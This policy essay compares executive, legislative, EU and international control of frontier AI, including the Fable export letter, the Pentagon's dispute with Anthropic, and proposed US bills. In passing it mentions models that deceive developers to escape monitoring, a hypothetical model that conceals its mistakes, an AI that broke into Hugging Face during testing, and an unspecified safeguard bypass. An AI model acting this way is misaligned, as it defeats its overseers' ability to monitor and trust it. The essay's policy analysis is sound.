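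Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The draft had given the government 90 days to test a model before release. Sacks got this cut to a maximum of 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary, although others wanted it to be compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Trump's supporters disagreed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had asked him for mandatory testing.

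The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose, get it. The scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at AI research, the ability that the companies' own researchers fear most.

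Trump relied on the general powers of the presidency and cited no particular statute for the framework. That is enough for a voluntary scheme, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a compulsory one would have needed a statute. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer who thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order.

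### Two models withdrawn by letter

Ten days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so for two weeks the government restricted use of the models inside the company as well as their release.

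The letter followed a report from Amazon about a way around Fable's safeguards. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic objected that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described their evidence only orally. Its staff reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found that it exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders assess it.

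Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but the letter came without warning. It was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. He later lifted the restrictions after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW reports that he kept the right to reimpose them.

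Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique and passes requests that use it to an older model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains. Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds both uses novel. People who send questions to Fable receive answers but not the model itself, and the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an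 export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person.

The government's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called *distillation*, so giving access to the model would hand over part of the technology. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this would persuade a court. Under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), calling the legal authority plausible but the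 facts murky.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic complied while it negotiated. A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so challengers in court must mostly argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. BIS's export rule *§ 756.3 Judicial review of agency action* allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone. The restrictions on Fable lasted 19 days, too short for most lawsuits to reach a judgment.

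### When a request works like a licence

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the general public. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Because OpenAI had received no legal order, it had nothing to appeal, and the government did not have to defend its reasons.

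Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress critique, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it. Compliance is nominally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products. When Conner returned to the subject in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for the legal publication Lawfare, the administration had finished its framework but not released it. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it in early November.

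People with quite different politics agree with him. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a right-leaning think tank, describes the June order as an involuntary system of preapproval. The two episodes show that the government can delay a release against a company's wishes. They are weaker evidence that every new model now needs permission, since outsiders don't know how the government has handled later releases.

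A real licensing system would be an improvement in some ways. Someone who fails a driving test can find out what the examiner was looking for, practise and try again, but a frontier developer can't do this if the test and the pass mark are secret. The government has good reasons to classify details of a hacking test, because a developer who knew them could train a model to hide the abilities it measures. But the government could still publish the kinds of ability it tests, the deadline for a decision and how to contest one. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that any trigger, public or classified, should only start a closer examination, which would include how the developer plans to release the model and what has changed since its main training.

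### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's longest dispute with a developer was about restrictions that the administration thought were too strict. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. In September 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

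On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Officials ordered Claude's removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their defence work. OpenAI had meanwhile signed a contract for classified systems.

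Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the statutes' wording differs.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
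| First ruling | March: suspended the government's measures | April: left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract was not an adversary engaged in sabotage. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

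The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition from the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

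Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

The majority is right that an army needs to know what its equipment will do, but the Pentagon could have met that need by buying from someone else. The designation went further by also controlling what other companies may use in defence work. The majority's reasoning is also very broad, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. It would apply equally to a model that refuses to help design a biological weapon. The Pentagon now has wide discretion to decide whether such a refusal is a risk.

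The executive's own conduct also raises doubts about the urgency it claimed. Hegseth certified that an urgent security interest required immediate action, but the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. A six-month removal period could explain this, but the continued use suggests that commanders found the model more useful than dangerous.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law requires, and that the ruling extends a statute about hostile foreigners to every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) that the government opposed a full-court rehearing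 on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood then.

On the same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that the company's terms barred uses such as battlefield management and weapons development. The appeals court had described only the two narrower bans.

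### Executive direction in China

China's executive has fewer rivals for control. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require a company to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it offers the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion. The rules also govern political content. They exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so, like the American measures, they do little to limit training. The State Council, China's cabinet, has mostly pushed for faster adoption. Its August 2025 plan aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

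On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

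Beijing therefore gave companies a list before fully enforcing it, and left out the remote access that Washington had restricted by secret letter. Beijing's approach shows that an executive can announce its criteria in advance without giving up much control. It doesn't make Chinese companies safer from their government, because courts in China answer to the Communist Party and a developer there could not expect to win a ruling like Judge Lin's.

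### What secrecy and sudden changes cost

Suspicion of retaliation is hard to dispel when the government keeps its reasons secret. Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months when the June letter arrived, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it difficult to tell whether the letter was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a disliked company. Some evidence suggests it was not retaliation. Commerce lifted the restrictions within three weeks, and the government also held back an OpenAI model, though it was on better terms with that company. Conner himself accepts that the June action may have been legitimate. Judge Lin's finding concerned the Pentagon, not the Commerce Department, and no court has ruled on the motive for the letter.

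Conner also worries about possible abuses, though nobody has shown that any have happened. For instance, the government could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold up a company when the president's family had invested in its competitor. Published criteria would at least let a company compare its treatment with a rival's.

An executive can also undo its decisions as quickly as it makes them. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, and a later president could do the same to the June 2026 order. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have put export controls on the weights of advanced models. A year later it was stretching older rules to cover access to Fable. A developer that plans a training run months ahead cannot know which policy will apply when the model is ready.

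Foreign customers have the same problem. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that customers can download leading Chinese models and run them anywhere, beyond the reach of an American order. In mid-2026, Chinese models already handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Low prices explain part of that share, and the June letter came too late to explain most of it. But another sudden withdrawal would give customers one more reason to choose Chinese models, which would work against the U.S. president's aim of staying ahead of China.

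An election does not settle who makes these decisions either. Voters returned Trump to office in 2024 after he had promised to repeal Biden's AI rules, long before Mythos existed. In May 2026, a phone call from a man who no longer worked for the government stopped an order on the day it was due to be signed. Conner would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model if the government disclosed the restriction and the courts could review it. That would keep most of the advantage of speed, but Congress would have to write it into law.

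## The view that legislatures should decide by law

Conner's proposed law would limit a president's emergency powers. Many legislators want to go further and write the rules for frontier AI themselves, deciding which developers are covered, what those developers must show before going ahead, and who can stop them.

### The case for a statute

A statute binds every developer in the country, including those that would never join a voluntary agreement. In the two companies' prisoner's dilemma, a company gains at most 2 more by racing than by pacing, so a legal penalty above 2 makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. Companies that obey a legal limit on the pace of development also avoid the antitrust problem, because they are following the law rather than agreeing among themselves to slow down.

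Legislatures do much of their work in public, so outsiders can find mistakes before a rule takes effect. On 4 June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, although state laws covered them. Seven weeks later, the two introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers such models. Nobody outside the government could have corrected the secret letter to Anthropic in this way.

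A statute also sets out criteria that companies can plan for and judges can hold officials to. A later legislature can amend the statute, and a court can strike it down.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Democratic senator Adam Schiff (2026) draws a lesson from social media, arguing that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

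### What is already law

Before California passed SB 53, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in a statement released by Senator Wiener's office that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with revenues above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, defined as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California can fine a developer that breaks its own plan, but SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a training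 run or a release.

New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the final law. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

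The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one able to do a wide range of tasks, poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that mark. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

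Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, but did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

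The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is far too little to deter a large company from racing.

### The proposals compared

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills before Congress by early December 2026. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, so far without Obernolte's formal support. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

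Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that their definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans.

The companies have written proposals too. Anthropic published a framework in June and later shared a draft bill based on it with members of Congress, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. OpenAI also released a blueprint in June, which appears to be *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed that month. On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing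 the frontier.

In the table, "federal courts" means that companies can normally ask a federal court to review a federal agency's decision. A dash marks a feature that published accounts of the proposal do not describe. The entry for FRONTIER is based on the July text.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Power to block | Appeal | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, checked by licensed outside reviewers; the commerce secretary in an emergency | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Suspend or restrict a model if a catastrophe is imminent | Federal courts | Rules on safety plans every year; size thresholds every two years |
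| MONITOR Act | The government, relying on outside reviewers | Release of an advanced model | No release without approval | Federal courts | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Department, with its own evaluators | Internal use, release, or growth in capability | Block a release, limit the pace, halt a model in an emergency | Federal courts | – |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Congress | AI at or above human level, or able to dominate humans | Permanent ban on development and use | Federal courts | None |
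| Amodei's five principles | Government, with testers it licenses | Training, internal use or release of a new frontier model | Block any of these; a possible 60 to 90 day wait before the model helps build its successor | A defined administrative process | – |
| Anthropic's June framework and draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Very large models from companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Halt a model that poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | A judge hears the case before any halt | – |
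| OpenAI's June blueprint | The developer, after a government test | Release | None | No refusal to appeal | – |

The proposals also differ on what happens if a government review runs late. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the government having enough testers. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would also generally allow release if the NSA had not finished its review within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a late review would normally keep the model off the market.

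FRONTIER's safety test may be easier to pass than it sounds. The July text requires enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage has an expected harm of $10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were worth more than that. A widely used model's expected benefits might well exceed that amount. A fixed ceiling on risk, such as the one the AI Futures Project suggests, would not let a developer offset danger with profits or convenience.

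Few of the plans require companies to renew a government permission. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter and have it reapproved every ten years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress itself would approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Ten years is longer than large language models have been commercial products, so the reapproval would do little to keep the rules current.

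### Which decisions the rules reach

Most of these rules leave the decision to train with the developer. The state laws require disclosure. The EU's Act requires notice of a very large training run, but the Commission's strongest powers concern access to the European market. MONITOR and OpenAI's blueprint apply at release. FRONTIER leaves ordinary decisions about internal use and release to the developer's safety plan, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that an emergency order could suspend a model inside the company.

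The SAFE AI Act draft would apply earlier in development. It would let the regulator require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. The regulator could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers look broad enough to impose several of the AI Futures Project's proposals, including its limits on how companies use computing power and its nine-month minimum age for models that help with AI research. Officials who relied on such a statute would also have a much easier case to defend in court than Lutnick had in June.

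Amodei's speed limit also restricts how companies build the next model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. How much this would slow a company depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose the successor needs *W* days of work with the old model, and the new one makes that work *s* times faster. Without a wait, the job takes *W*/*s* days. With a wait of *w* days (less than *W*), the staff work at the old speed for *w* days and then at the new speed, so the job takes *w* + (*W* − *w*)/*s* days. The delay is the difference:

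delay = *w*(1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model speeds up research by 10%, a 90-day wait delays the successor by about 8 days. The delay is 45 days if the model doubles the speed of research, and 81 days if it makes research ten times faster. The rule would therefore hardly affect ordinary progress but would slow a runaway process a good deal. It would also let AI build on its own latest work only about four times a year, or six with a 60-day wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26 such steps a year, and the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would allow little more than one. None of these rules limits the size of each step, though. A developer might also argue that an improved version of an old model was not a new one.

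Sanders and Casar would have Congress set the limit on AI development, which answers the complaint that companies should not decide how far AI goes. Their definition would be hard to apply. Today's models already outperform most people at some cognitive tasks and do badly at others, so a court would have to decide which tasks count. Nobody could safely complete the other test, which is whether a system could overthrow the government.

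### One model under two regimes

Suppose Congress has passed the SAFE AI Act and the regulator lets a company train a model with at most three times the computing power it used for its last one. An American company that planned a fivefold increase would have to shrink the training run or persuade the regulator to raise the cap.

After training, government evaluators test Heron before the staff can use it. They approve it for internal work but find that it sometimes conceals its mistakes. The commerce secretary then blocks the public release because Heron falls short of a federal safety standard. The company sues. Unless the final statute sets different rules, the judge will ask whether the secretary stayed within the law and gave reasons the evidence supports, not whether Heron is safe. Even if the company wins, the judge may send the decision back to the secretary. Heron normally stays off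 the market in the meantime.

In the EU, the company can train and release Heron without approval, though it must notify the Commission and assess the risks. Suppose the Commission evaluates the model three months after release and finds the same concealment. The Commission can ask the company to commit to fixing the problem and, if its commitments fall short, require it to withdraw Heron from the European market. The company then has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. The withdrawal normally applies during the case, unless the court suspends it.

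If the American officials are wrong about Heron, the company loses months of sales. If the European officials are right, the public has already used a dangerous model for three months, and nobody can withdraw it if the company published the weights. Requiring approval before release suits dangers that could be irreversible, but it needs officials who can finish their tests on time.

### Whether a legislature is fast enough

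In June, Anthropic's chief executive compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The slow progress of AI legislation in Congress partly supports the comparison. The Great American AI Act was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, thought that AI legislation could not be rushed.

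The November elections improved the odds that Congress will pass AI legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a delaying tactic. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach but that an override would be pretty hard, or would require much weaker rules. He suggests starting with measures that both parties like, such as whistleblower protection, and adding others to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

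A law can take effect long after it passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act would begin 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those parts would start in September 2028, well after Pachocki thinks a burst of advances could begin. Defining a law's terms can take even longer. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

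Legislators can shorten the wait by giving officials a few powers right away. The SAFE draft would let the commerce secretary halt a dangerous model almost immediately. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the Department of Homeland Security to write the act's rules within 90 days. A developer that defied an emergency shutdown order would owe up to $20 million a day. That is about $7.3 billion a year, enough to matter even to a frontier developer.

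Acting quickly can also leave gaps in a bill. Lieu and Moran introduced theirs two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

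### Whose expertise the law relies on

Members of Congress cannot judge whether a monitor reliably catches a deceptive model, so each bill assigns that work to others. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed independent organisations would judge the largest developers' safety plans. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that this approach draws on specialists' knowledge and lets standards change without a new law. Gottheimer doubts that outside testers have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviews, which is a serious objection for tests of hacking or biological weapons.

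Outside reviewers may also be too close to the companies they review. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, argues that Amodei's plan would give power over the whole industry to evaluators with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The commentary does not show that any evaluator has misjudged a model, but AI safety is a small field where many people know each other. FRONTIER deals with financial ties better than personal ones. It would require reviewers to report their funding and prove their independence from the industry, and it would bar a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other.

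Government evaluators have the opposite problem. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's nominally independent AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office. The three main bills would all put their regulator in the same department, which also sent the June letter to Anthropic. Under FRONTIER's July text, the commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge. Congress could write detailed criteria and still leave a president with a good deal of influence over how officials apply them.

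Some drafting choices also favour developers in less visible ways. The July text lets officials raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. Only Congress could then extend the rules to cover it.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Trump's complaint is nearly the opposite of the charge of self-interest: he asks when an industry's leaders ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. The size thresholds make one common form of regulatory capture less likely, since small competitors would escape most of the burden. Anthropic's draft bill is a better reason for suspicion. Under it, only the Commerce Department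 could act against a model, and only through a judge in Washington. If that had been the law in June, Lutnick would probably have needed to persuade a judge before taking Fable offline. The bill would protect developers from arbitrary orders, which they have good reason to fear, but it would also slow down justified ones.

Amodei's principles are considerably stricter than that draft because they would let the government block training and internal use through an administrative process. The draft would also override some state laws, whereas thezvi notes that Amodei now opposes broad *preemption*, in which a national law removes the states' power to legislate on the same matter.

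### What happens to state laws

The industry has wanted federal preemption of state AI laws for years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

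Companies do have a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, told a December panel that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He argued that the cost falls hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed speed-up in AI adoption, so the estimate is a poor measure of the cost of conflicting laws. Frontier safety laws also apply to a handful of very rich companies, which can afford the extra reporting.

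Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, worries that states would lose the power to respond to new dangers. He criticised a proposal to block state rules for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection is strongest if the federal law is weak, because preemption would then remove working state rules before Congress had agreed on better ones. LawAI opposed the Great American AI Act as drafted but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

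Congress has moved in that direction. FRONTIER's July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. On 19 November, Trahan announced a switch to "floor preemption", under which states may demand more than federal law but not less, as with the federal minimum wage. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs likewise calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

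A floor is harder to apply to safety rules that differ in kind than to wages, where $12 is more than $10. If federal law required developers to send dangerous test results to officials in confidence and a state required them to publish the results, the state rule would inform more people but might help attackers. Congress would have to say who decides which rule protects the public better.

### Developers beyond the border

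A national law binds companies that develop or sell AI in the country. This gives the United States unusual influence, because five of the leading developers are based there and a company cannot quickly move a large data centre abroad. The EU's influence comes from its market instead. Its rules apply to any developer that offers a model there, wherever the model was trained, but a company can avoid them by not offering the model in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

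Neither approach can stop a Chinese company from training a model in China for Chinese customers. If that company publishes the weights, American and European users can download them even if it has no office there. Gottheimer has also introduced a bill to bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices, but it would not stop private users from running them or slow Chinese developers' work on new ones. A domestic speed limit can therefore prevent an American company from losing to a less careful American rival, but not from losing to a foreign one. How much that matters depends on how long the American lead is and whether other governments will accept similar limits.

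## The view that the decision belongs to an international body

National laws cannot restrain foreign developers, whose mistakes can affect everyone. If a model helps someone design a contagious virus, the virus will infect people whose governments had no influence over the model. These people also have an interest in AI's benefits, such as new medicines. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

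The power to build AI is very unevenly spread. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

The case for an international body also rests on the claim that states will slow down only if they can see others doing the same. In the harsher version of the race, a side that races alone gets 5, each side gets 4 if both pace themselves, and each gets 2 if both race. Suppose inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the rival to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, which is less than 4 once *d* exceeds one third. Inspectors could therefore miss some cheats and still make cheating worse on average than pacing, as long as they caught more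 than a third in time.

### Four kinds of body

People who want an international body to decide can mean very different things by it.

| Body | What it could decide | What it would leave to others | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientific panel that advises | What the evidence shows | Every decision about building AI | The UN's AI panel |
| An agency that inspects | Whether companies and countries meet agreed standards | Usually, the punishment | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
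| A treaty that sets limits | A pace or a ceiling for all its members | How each state makes its companies comply | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| A joint project that builds | Training, internal use and release of its own models | What developers outside the project do | CERN, Europe's shared physics laboratory |

Only the treaty and the joint project would take decisions about the course of frontier AI development away from developers and national governments. The UN has neither an AI treaty nor a joint AI project.

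### What the UN can do now

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, are its first co-chairs. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans a full one for 2027.

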